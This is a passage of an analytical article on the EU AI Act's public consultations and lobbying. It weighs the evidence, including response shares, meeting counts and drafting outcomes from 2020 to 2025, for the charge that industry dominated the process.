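# Public consultation on the EU AI Act and the charge that industry dominated it

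## How the European Commission consults the public before it proposes a law

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for AI systems in uses it lists as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring. It also places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose laws like the AI Act. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, then amend the draft and must agree on one text before it becomes law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Companies, trade associations, campaign groups and academics tried to shape the text throughout. Critics, above all Corporate Europe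 Observatory (CEO), a Brussels research and campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying of the EU, charge that industry dominated the input. Much of the evidence on that charge comes from the Commission's consultation procedure.

### The duty to consult

Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to "carry out broad consultations with parties concerned" so that EU action is coherent and transparent (European Union, 2020). Article 11(1) requires the EU institutions to give citizens and representative associations a chance to make their views known. Article 11 does not set a minimum length for consultations, require a balance between interests or oblige the Commission to do what respondents ask.

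The Commission's detailed rules are in Better Regulation, its internal guidelines and toolbox for preparing, consulting on and evaluating laws. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) describes these rules as instructions to the Commission's own staff, which outsiders cannot treat as legally binding. Officials can ask for an exemption, for instance in an emergency, to meet a legal deadline, or where there is "a political imperative to move ahead quickly", but they should then explain the choice publicly. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission was still revising the rules in October 2026. Someone who thinks officials broke the rules can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies but cannot force them to change course.

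### From first notice to adopted proposal

The Commission's first public step is a call for evidence, a notice of three or four pages in which officials describe the problem, the options and the likely effects of each. It is published on Have Your Say, the Commission website where anyone can comment on planned and proposed EU measures. If the notice is published on its own, people have four weeks to comment.

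For larger initiatives, the Commission also holds a public consultation, an open questionnaire that anyone may answer, normally for at least 12 weeks. It must do so when it prepares an impact assessment, which is normally required when a measure is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and there is a real choice of options. Very technical initiatives are an exception. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023) advises officials to keep the questionnaire to ten pages, put general questions for lay people before specialised ones, and let respondents upload a position paper.

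Officials do not always keep to 12 weeks, and business has complained about this too. BusinessEurope (2022), the main federation of European employers, objected that the consultation on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, ran for only ten weeks, including Easter. It also objected that a consultation of selected groups on technical standards ran for three and a half weeks across Christmas.

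That shorter exercise was a targeted consultation, in which officials approach particular groups through a workshop, a survey or interviews. Some are by invitation only. Targeted consultations suit narrow technical questions, but they are also where a well-connected group can most easily gain an advantage. In the guidelines, the Commission tells staff to avoid giving some stakeholders privileged access, and under the toolbox staff should publish their selection criteria and the names of those selected. Officials can also draw on expert groups, which are panels that advise the Commission on a defined mandate.

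Officials must publish a factual summary of at most five pages within eight weeks of the close of a public consultation. A longer synopsis report, which also covers targeted consultations, follows when all the consultation work is finished. In it, officials should explain how far they took views into account and why they rejected some suggestions.

The synopsis becomes an annex to the impact assessment, the report in which officials compare policy options. The department sends a draft of that report to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission that judges whether the analysis is sound but leaves the political choice to the commissioners. The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. It gave the first draft for the AI Act a negative opinion. After a negative opinion, the department must submit a new version. After two, only the vice-president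 responsible for Better Regulation can let the initiative go ahead.

The public usually sees the impact assessment and the Board's opinion only when the Commission publishes the proposal. For example, the Commission published its impact assessment for the European Health Data Space alongside the draft regulation, according to a guide for campaigners by the public-health alliance EPHA (2025). Respondents therefore learn how officials used their contributions only after the Commission has written its main choices into the proposal.

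After the Commission adopts a proposal, it opens one more round of consultation, in which anyone can comment on the proposal and its impact assessment for eight weeks. The Commission sends a neutral summary of the comments to Parliament and Council. The two legislators then negotiate, and groups that want changes mostly seek them through meetings, letters and draft amendments.

The AI Act went through the early steps in 2020, under the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2017), the edition before the present one. Officials then announced impact assessments in an opening notice called an inception impact assessment, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)219* (2021) records. The 2021 reform combined the notice and the questionnaire under the call for evidence. Because the two were separate in 2020, the AI Act has two sets of early responses, and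 figures for one do not apply to the other.

### What a response can do

A contribution can give officials a fact they lacked, such as the cost of a test or a harm missing from the draft options. It also puts a position on the public record, where journalists, rivals and researchers can find it, but it does not count as a vote. Respondents select themselves, and the European Commission warns in the toolbox that their replies do not represent the EU population. It advises officials against using statistical weighting to correct for this, because they rarely know enough about who is missing. If they need representative opinion, they should commission a survey.

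The Commission's toolbox says officials should report results by type of respondent and give the numbers behind each percentage. Saying that 67% of respondents support a law is of little use if 74% of industry and 32% of citizens do. The toolbox also contains a "stakeholder credibility test". Officials ask how long an organisation has existed, how well it knows the subject, whom it represents, how useful its past contributions were and how seriously others take it, and the Commission alone decides how to weight the answers. This is a reasonable way to sift evidence, but an old trade association will pass more easily than a new campaign group.

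As a rule of thumb, ten or more identical replies point to a campaign, and officials should then analyse them separately from the rest. This can matter a great deal, as shown by the consultation on sustainable corporate governance, a plan to make companies handle social and environmental issues better in their operations. The consultation ran from 26 October 2020 to 8 February 2021. According to the European Commission's *Comments of the Commission on a request for information*, 473,461 replies came in through the online form. Campaigns organised by NGOs and trade unions accounted for 472,606 of them (99.8%), leaving 855 other replies.

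Friends of the Earth Europe and its partners had also gathered 122,785 signatures on a petition. Before emailing the names as a PDF, they asked how the Commission would treat them. The signatures never appeared in the chart of responses on the consultation website. The factual summary also left them out at first, and it broke down only the views of the 855. In November 2021 ten organisations complained to the Ombudsman. They argued that the Commission had created a two-tier system because it summarised the views of businesses and associations in a short public document while officials were still writing the proposal, but published its analysis of the campaign replies later, in a 247-page annex.

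The Commission answered that its own toolbox calls for separate analysis, that the website generates the chart automatically from the online form, and that it could not verify the signatures. It had added the number of signatures to the summary after the first protest. Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, had already pointed out in *Letter from the European Ombudsman to the European Commission* (2021) that the campaign replies were nearly identical, which should have made them easy to summarise.

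The European Ombudsman kept to that view in her December 2022 *Decision on how the European Commission carried out a public consultation*. She reasoned that the instruction to analyse campaigns separately does not allow officials to leave their content out of the summary. She called the Commission's approach regrettable and suggested that it include an overview of campaign views in future summaries and tell organisers clearly how to submit campaign replies. But the Commission had adopted its proposal ten months earlier, and she closed the case without further inquiries.

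Both sides had a point. Half a million copies of one answer contain little more information than a single copy, but they do show that many people cared enough to send it. Whether the consultation looks like an overwhelming win for civil society or a contest among 855 respondents depends on how those copies are counted, which makes dominance hard to measure.

### Three measures of dominance

The charge that industry dominated the consultation can mean that industry sent most of the replies, got most of the meetings, or got its way. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

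Participation share is the proportion of consultation responses that come from one type of respondent. It is fairly easy to calculate, since the Commission publishes contributions and asks respondents to identify themselves by category. But campaigns that generate many responses can distort it, as they did in the corporate governance case, and so can the way respondents are counted and categorised. A trade association with thousands of members counts once, while a large company can respond in its own name and again through several associations. A think tank funded mainly by companies may be listed under research. The share also doesn't reflect what the responses contain. In the United States, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found that business was the largest group among 2,664 substantive comments on federal AI policy, with 709, but that civil society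 and university comments cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length.

Access share is the proportion of recorded meetings with officials or legislators that went to one type of interest. To calculate it, researchers have to classify each visitor listed in the meeting registers that commissioners, their close advisers, senior officials and members of the European Parliament publish. Kergueno and colleagues, writing for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, used such records to study Omnibus I. This package cut back EU sustainability rules, including the due diligence directive that had grown out of the corporate governance consultation. They compared the meeting records with corporate lobbying positions and concluded that large companies and US-linked interests had been over-represented. A campaign can therefore submit large numbers of consultation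 responses while its opponents still have better access to policymakers when the law is revised.

Meeting counts have weaknesses. Registers omit phone calls, chance conversations and many contacts with the junior staff who do the drafting. A ten-minute courtesy visit counts the same as a long session on the wording of an article. Firms that a law will regulate have practical reasons to ask for meetings, and officials have reasons to hear them, so some of industry's high share would be expected even in a fair process. A high share is more troubling if officials turned other groups away, but registers do not normally list refusals.

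A group influences a legal text when its input causes a change in the text. Influence is the most important claim to establish and the hardest. A researcher needs successive drafts, dated position papers, and preferably internal documents or interviews that show why the drafters changed their minds. A match between the final text and a lobby's wishes is not enough, because the drafters may have already held the same view, or a member state may have insisted on it for its own reasons. Close copying of a group's wording is stronger evidence, particularly if nobody else proposed it. Comparing drafts can also understate influence, because it misses the large effect a group has when it persuades officials to leave an idea out of the first draft.

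### What research finds about bias in EU consultations

*Determinants of Upper-Class Dominance in the Heavenly Chorus* (Rasmussen and Carroll, 2014) and *Explaining Participation Bias in the European Commission's Online Consultations* (Røed and Hansen, 2018) both find a skew towards business across many Commission consultations. The skew is stronger on technical questions and on issues that attract little public attention. This may be because a firm with money at stake can pay a specialist to work through a difficult questionnaire, while a citizen or a small NGO will answer one only if they are already thinking about the subject.

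*Designing Stakeholder Consultations* (Bunea, 2017) and *Countering Bias?* (Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger, 2020) find that the design of the Commission's consultations reduces the skew in who takes part. This is compatible with evidence of a skew, since the design can reduce it without removing it. Both sets of results concern participation, however, and a law could still be one-sided even if the respondents were balanced.

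These findings suggest that consultations on AI should favour business because the subject is technical, but should also bring in other groups because it has had a great deal of public attention. The skew may well differ between a broad questionnaire on the risks of AI and a workshop on the duties of model developers, so a figure from one consultation is a poor guide to the next.

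## The 2020 White Paper consultation and the Commission's 2021 proposal

The complaint that industry had too much say over EU AI policy predates the public consultation on the AI Act. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (European Commission, *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). It chose them from about 500 applications, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making and won one of the seats. The experts were to write ethics guidelines for AI and recommend policy and investment measures. The Commission later based its plans for regulation on the guidelines.

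Counts of the group vary because members came and went. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), a newspaper investigation, lists 56 members: 26 from business, 21 academics, six from civil society organisations and three from public agencies. *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) puts the final group at 50, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. By both counts, business had 46% of the seats, about four times as many as civil society.

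Thibault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation in the group, told EUobserver that six civil society members was far too few and that nobody knew the selection criteria. The confederation joined only after one of its member unions withdrew to make room. Internal documents show that officials originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the group, replied that its work went well beyond ethics and that it needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. That explains the large number of companies but not why the group had only six civil society organisations.

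The best evidence that these numbers mattered comes from a dispute over "red lines", uses of AI that the EU would ban outright. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who led the work on them, told EUobserver that the advisory group's chair, a former Nokia executive, instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The group settled on a list of "critical concerns" instead. But other members refused when Google's representative suggested pasting part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the EU text. The Commission's 2021 proposal also contained four prohibited practices, so if Metzinger's account is right, industry blocked red lines in the advisory group but did not stop the Commission from proposing them.

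### Who answered in 2020

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a discussion document setting out possible measures before a formal proposal. With it came an online questionnaire on support for AI development, options for regulation, and safety and liability, which was open for more than 16 weeks, until 14 June. The Commission then published an inception impact assessment, the early notice of a planned law, which received more than 130 comments according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and had received 304 comments on it when the feedback period closed on 6 August, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

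The White Paper questionnaire drew far more replies than either later round. In the results that the European Commission published, the total is 1,215: 406 from citizens, 352 from business, 160 from civil society including trade unions, 152 from academia, 73 from public authorities and 72 from others. (Officials sometimes give a total above 1,250, which probably includes papers that people sent in without filling in the form.)

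The participation share of business depends heavily on the denominator:

- Out of all 1,215 responses, business sent 29%, less than the 33% that came from citizens.
- Without the citizens, 809 responses remain, and business sent 43.5% of them.
- Set against civil society alone, business sent 2.2 responses for every one, or 69% of the two groups' combined total.

The middle figure seems the fairest test of a charge about organised interests, because it leaves out individual citizens and compares organisations with organisations. People who deny that industry dominated can quote the first figure, while those who make the charge can quote the last. But the last figure is too narrow, because it ignores universities and public authorities, many of which also wanted strict rules. On the middle figure, business was easily the largest group of organisations but fell short of a majority.

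### What the organisations wanted

The number of respondents from each group matters more if the groups disagree. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used the questionnaire to measure how far they disagreed. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Business made up 39.8% of the remaining 505 organisations.

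Only 52 of the 201 business respondents worked in technology. That is roughly one in ten of the whole sample, which counts against the idea that technology companies dominated the 2020 consultation numerically. However, the filtering may have removed some technology companies. The Commission had counted 352 business responses, and foreign companies stayed in the sample only if they reported a location in the EU.

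Tallberg and his co-authors then built two scores from the questionnaire, each the average of six answers on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The first measures concern that AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder to get compensation, or be inaccurate. The second measures support for strict rules on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The scores below are the predicted averages for each group from their statistical model.

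| Type of organisation | Number in sample | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and less keen on strict rules. Their score of 4.18 out of 5 still shows clear support for regulation, so the replies do not put industry on the opposite side from everyone else. Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the evidence for that difference is weak. The study found no statistically reliable difference between the two in support for strict rules.

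The gap between business and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Tallberg and colleagues measured industry strength with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which rates countries on factors such as AI start-ups and investment. From the bottom to the top of that scale, a business respondent's predicted concern falls from about 4.1 to 3.8, and its predicted support for strict rules from 4.4 to 4.1. They had expected the wider gap, reasoning that companies in such countries have more to gain from a common market with light rules, while NGOs and unions there have seen more of the problems AI can cause. The consultation data fit that explanation but cannot test it directly.

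Nobody knows the full set of organisations with a stake in AI rules, so the study could not calculate how biased its sample was and is cautious about generalising from it. It also could not cover organisations that used other channels, such as meetings. It notes that the spread of respondents "does not suggest grave asymmetries", which is a reasonable reading of the 39.8% figure, but that figure does not measure access.

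The questions were also rather general, so a company could call human oversight very important and still lobby to check its own compliance. The written comments show such disagreements more clearly. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation", while PICUM, an NGO that works for undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to evaluate compliance.

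### Comparing the answers with the proposal

Respondents also uploaded 408 position papers. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) analysed these and the questionnaire's free-text answers for the Commission. Andrea Renda led the team. He works at the Brussels think tank CEPS and had been a member of the expert group. EUobserver reported that he held a Google-funded university chair until 2020, and that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were paying members of CEPS. Renda replied that he had acted independently and that Google had never interfered. His team extracted at most three main arguments from each paper, so its counts of those arguments are minimums.

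The proposal put binding requirements only on high-risk uses, as most business respondents had wanted, and left other systems mostly to voluntary codes of conduct. Science|Business (2020), a news service on research policy, reported that 54.6% of business respondents supported this limit. Among all respondents, 42.5% supported it and 30.6% were sceptical, according to *Commission* (Wahl, 2020), a short report for a legal journal.

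But the Commission had already proposed this limit in the White Paper. The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with it, so it cannot have come from their answers. Companies may have helped to introduce it earlier, through the expert group or in meetings, but 2020 consultation responses are not evidence of that. More respondents overall supported the limit than doubted it, and officials could have kept it for that reason alone.

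Industry influence is more plausible on the question of who checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements. In the free-text answers that Renda and colleagues sorted, 32 respondents asked for independent outside assessment and 29 wanted to avoid burdensome procedures. Those 32 included car makers and NGOs, whose responses were partly coordinated among the NGOs. On a related question about enforcement, 14 favoured self-assessment and 11 favoured outside bodies or experts. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that a new assessment regime would be "a significant bottleneck" for AI in Europe.

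The Commission then proposed letting companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring and credit scoring. It kept outside checks mainly for products that already needed them, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. This was much closer to the Chamber's position than to that of the NGOs.

There was also a practical reason for the choice. Outside assessment relies on notified bodies, which are organisations that member states authorise to certify products. Renda and colleagues found that suitably qualified ones were "in extremely short supply", and estimated that certifying a system that cost €170,000 to develop would add €16,800 to €23,000. Those findings could have led officials to choose self-assessment without any lobbying. But the research team had tested its estimates of compliance costs at workshops with experts and industry, so companies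 had a way to influence the evidence that would not show up in a count of questionnaire responses. It is hard to say how much weight each consideration had without the drafts and internal notes from those months.

The proposal on biometric identification in public, such as facial recognition in a station, gave neither side what it asked for. At least 19 position papers called for a ban, almost half of them from NGOs. Of the 34 business papers that discussed the technology, only one called for a ban. At least another 19 papers supported allowing it with tight safeguards. The Commission proposed to ban the police from using live identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks. Police forces and interior ministries had obvious reasons to want those exceptions, so the low business support for a full ban is not enough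 to show that industry was responsible for them.

Business also lost some arguments. At least 24 business papers said that the Commission's working definition of AI was too broad, and only five said it was too narrow, while academics and NGOs mostly leaned towards calling it too narrow. The 2021 proposal nevertheless defined AI broadly, covering statistical methods and rule-based software as well as machine learning. Businesses also disagreed with each other about a voluntary quality label for AI. At least 11 business associations were sceptical, but most of the large companies that mentioned it were in favour.

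### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's objections

The Commission's own reviewers were unhappy with how officials had used the consultation. The department in charge submitted its draft impact assessment in November 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board discussed it on 16 December and rejected it. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), which reproduces both of the Board's opinions, gives three main reasons. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with other planned rules, especially on liability. It focused on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. It also left unclear whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market.

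The Board listed the consultation sixth among seven things to improve. It told the department to make better use of the results and to discuss the views of different groups "in a more balanced way throughout the report", including those of small and medium-sized enterprises and relevant minorities.

Critics of industry influence can fairly cite the Board's criticism as evidence that officials handled the responses badly, but it is weaker evidence that they favoured industry. The Board did not say whose views the draft overplayed, and the only group it named as needing more attention was smaller businesses. It also wanted a firmer justification for the four prohibited practices and the list of high-risk systems, which companies opposed to those rules would have welcomed.

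The department submitted a new version of the report on 23 February 2021. The Board gave it a positive opinion in March, about a month before the Commission adopted the proposal, and noted "substantial changes and significant improvements". The Board did not mention the consultation again, and its only remaining criticism was that the report did not justify its cost figures or give their sources.

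### Was 2020 typical?

The Commission consulted again in late 2024, after the AI Act had become law, to prepare guidelines on what counts as an AI system and what the Act's bans cover. It received nearly 400 responses, about a third as many as in 2020, and CEPS analysed them for the Commission in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025).

| Type of respondent | 2020 White Paper | Late 2024 |
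|---|---|---|
| Business or industry | 29.0% | 47.2% |
| Citizens | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| Civil society | 13.2% | 14.1% |
| Academia | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Public authorities | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| Others | 5.9% | 13.3% |

CEPS concluded that there was "a heavy over-representation of industry and technical stakeholders". It put industry's share of responses at 47.2% by adding together companies that provide AI systems (15.1%), organisations that use them (11.2%) and other industry organisations (20.9%). Some of the users may not be businesses, so the true figure could be somewhat lower. *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), published by Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), overstates the share a little by describing the industry responses as a majority.

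Industry's share of respondents rose by more than half in four years, mostly because citizens fell from a third of respondents to about one in 17. Among organisations alone, industry's share rose from 43.5% to about 50%. The ratio of industry to civil society rose more sharply, from 2.2 to about 3.3, because industry's share of all respondents grew while civil society's barely did.

The 2020 questionnaire covered broad questions about whether and how to regulate AI, while the Commission's 2024 form had 88 questions, many of them about the exact meaning of terms in the Act. The Commission called the 2024 exercise a "targeted stakeholder consultation", a phrase reproduced in the response from AIOTI (2024), an industry association for connected devices. Few people without a professional interest would finish such a form, and research on earlier EU consultations suggests that it would produce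 a stronger skew towards business. Two consultations are not enough to establish a trend, but on this comparison the White Paper drew an unusually broad public.

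## Lobbying on general-purpose AI and the code of practice, 2022 to 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI, since a language model with no fixed use did not count as high-risk. At first the Commission saw no need to define the term, according to Council minutes that Schyns published in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory.

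General-purpose AI entered the Council's draft in November 2021, three months after the Commission stopped taking comments on its proposal through Have Your Say. In 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, proposed requirements for general-purpose systems, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took up the question that summer. The debate became much more intense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Better Regulation rules bind only the Commission, and neither Parliament nor the Council held a public consultation. They settled the final wording with the Commission in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between the three institutions.

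In its December 2022 position, the Council proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had carried out an impact assessment and consulted on how to adapt them. Schyns considered the proposal a win for large technology companies because it would have delayed the rules by at least a year and a half.

Without a questionnaire, researchers have no responses to sort by type of respondent. They have to rely on meeting records and leaked or released documents, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) collected.

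### What companies asked for in 2022

Schyns filed freedom of information requests with the Commission and Sweden's office to the EU, interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and analysed Parliament's meeting records. In a July 2022 paper to the Commission, Google argued that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their makers would find the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft told the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI.

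Google wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapts a model for a high-risk use, and Microsoft argued that nobody can meet high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose. That is a serious argument, since a developer cannot test a model for fairness in hiring without knowing that it will be used for hiring. But a start-up that built a hiring tool on Google's model would then have to meet the requirements alone, without having seen the training data.

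Small firms were wary for that reason. BSA, a software trade association that Microsoft created in 1988, organised a letter against the general-purpose rules. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign it. The alliance advised them not to.

### The meeting counts

Schyns also counted lobby meetings, using records that the data project Parltrack had downloaded from Parliament's website in January 2023. MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI, including 391 with companies and 174 with trade associations. These are the 565 meetings with business that CEO publicised.

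Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published that November, repeated the exercise for 2023 and added meetings of senior Commission officials.

| Recorded meetings on AI | Total | With business | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 13% |
| MEPs, 2023 to mid-October | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

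In its press release, Corporate Europe Observatory rounded the last two business shares down to 66% and 86%.

The registers have large gaps. Only MEPs with a formal role on a law had to report their meetings, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group recorded none on AI. Parliamentary assistants and diplomats in the Council did not have to report theirs, although one assistant told Schyns that assistants and advisers do the drafting. The true business share of meetings could be higher or lower than the recorded share.

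CEO counted a meeting if its listed subject mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on AI. A summary carried by the news site PYMNTS describes all 565 as meetings "on the AI Act", but some may have been about other AI matters. The totals also do not separate meetings about general-purpose AI from those about the rest of the law.

"Business" is much broader than Big Tech. Google had 28 meetings with MEPs up to January 2023, more than anyone else, but Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52, or 9% of the business total. The 9% is a minimum, because trade associations also lobbied for them. The consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18 meetings, and the manufacturers Siemens and Bosch were also in the top ten. A publishers' association that wanted AI developers to disclose their training data would also count as business, despite being on the opposite side from Google.

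As business's share of MEPs' meetings rose from 56% to 67%, civil society's share fell by only about three points. Most of the offsetting decline was among other visitors, such as academics and public bodies. MEPs' own preferences also affected who got meetings. In the earlier period, the centre-right and liberal groups held 61% of the meetings with companies and 23% of those with civil society, while the Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings.

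The Commission figure is harder to dismiss. Business sent 43.5% of organisations' replies to the White Paper in 2020 but had 87% of these meetings in 2023. Google alone had ten, while all civil society groups combined had twelve. The total is small, and officials may have wanted technical information from the companies, but that hardly accounts for a ratio of seven to one.

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) campaigns for the EU to restrict lobbying by large technology companies, as it has for tobacco companies, and tends to read events as victories for the technology companies. In November 2023, while the AI Act was still being negotiated, CEO wrote that weaker rules, no rules or a further delay would all suit Big Tech. But it explained how it coded Parliament's meetings, linked to the data and published the lobbying documents, so critics can check its work.

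### One demand, from lobby paper to final Act

In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of 2023. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea and proposed separate duties for makers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked. It may have, but the proposal also attracted lobbyists, and conservative MEPs had their own objections. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said the proposal would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

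Parliament wanted developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training. In papers sent during the trilogues, Google and Microsoft asked governments to delete this duty. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta also objected, and it sent member states a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' own working document, with Meta's preferred wording in the last column.

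The companies lost that argument. Article 53(1)(d) of the final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. This requirement is broader than Parliament's version, which covered only copyrighted material in generative models. But it provides less than the full list of works that the European Writers' Council wanted so that authors could find out whether a company had used their books.

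Microsoft got more of what it wanted on the Act's overall design. In October 2023 it asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. The final Act gives all general-purpose models some transparency and copyright duties, with exceptions for open-source models. It reserves the heavier safety duties for models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Google had wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models, so the Act could not have given both companies what they wanted.

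European governments had their own reasons to resist strict rules. France hoped that Mistral, a start-up founded in 2023, would become a European rival to OpenAI, and Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory blamed Big Tech's lobbying for the dispute, but Mistral was also lobbying. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued that Parliament's text would in effect ban European language models.

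The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. In February, Schyns had thought the trilogues "highly unlikely" to produce strict duties for general-purpose AI. Gil Gasiola (2025) notes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the resulting duties are binding. CEO said negotiators had severely weakened most of them and left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

### Drafting the code of practice

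The code of practice details how companies can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Torchio and Goodger (2025) point out in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, that no EU law lays down how to write such a code. The Commission could therefore design the process largely as it liked.

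The European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for the rules on general-purpose AI, began with a consultation from 30 July to 18 September 2024 that drew 427 responses. According to CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, 32% came from industry, 25% from rightsholders, 16% from civil society and 13% from academia. Industry sent two responses for every one from civil society, a slightly lower ratio than in 2020. Many rightsholders are also businesses, and adding them to industry would give business a 57% majority. But publishers and AI developers wanted opposite things on copyright, so that majority would not have been united on the issue.

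The AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 people took part in the process, which opened on 30 September. Participants sent 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

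The AI Office also invited companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024, before the first draft was out. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) says this was because these companies are the code's main addressees. The Commission also promised to share minutes with all participants.

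### The charge of "structural advantages"

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical account of the process based on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It concludes that Big Tech "enjoyed structural advantages from early on".

Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops, according to the report. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and plenary meetings. They submitted questions for these meetings in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Sources told the two groups that the promised workshop minutes never reached participants outside the workshops.

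Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft of the code, in March 2025. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

CEO and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The two groups' sources said these consultants summarised or reviewed written comments. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, CEPS, still had large technology companies as members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants.

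The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the groups' questions when the report came out. Wavestone cited client confidentiality, and CEPS did not respond. The chairs had written in the third draft that they tried to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". In January 2025 Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

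Google was right about the headcount, but a company in a small workshop with the drafters has a much better chance of persuading them than one of several hundred organisations voting on questions in an app.

There is nevertheless a good case for giving the companies more time with the drafters. They know how they test their models and which measures would be unworkable, and drafters cannot easily discuss such details with 1,000 people. The code is also voluntary, so it achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

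These reasons justify holding the workshops but not withholding the minutes from everyone else. Sharing the minutes would have done the companies little harm and let other participants answer their arguments. The need for signatures also gave the companies leverage. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

### How discrimination moved between drafts

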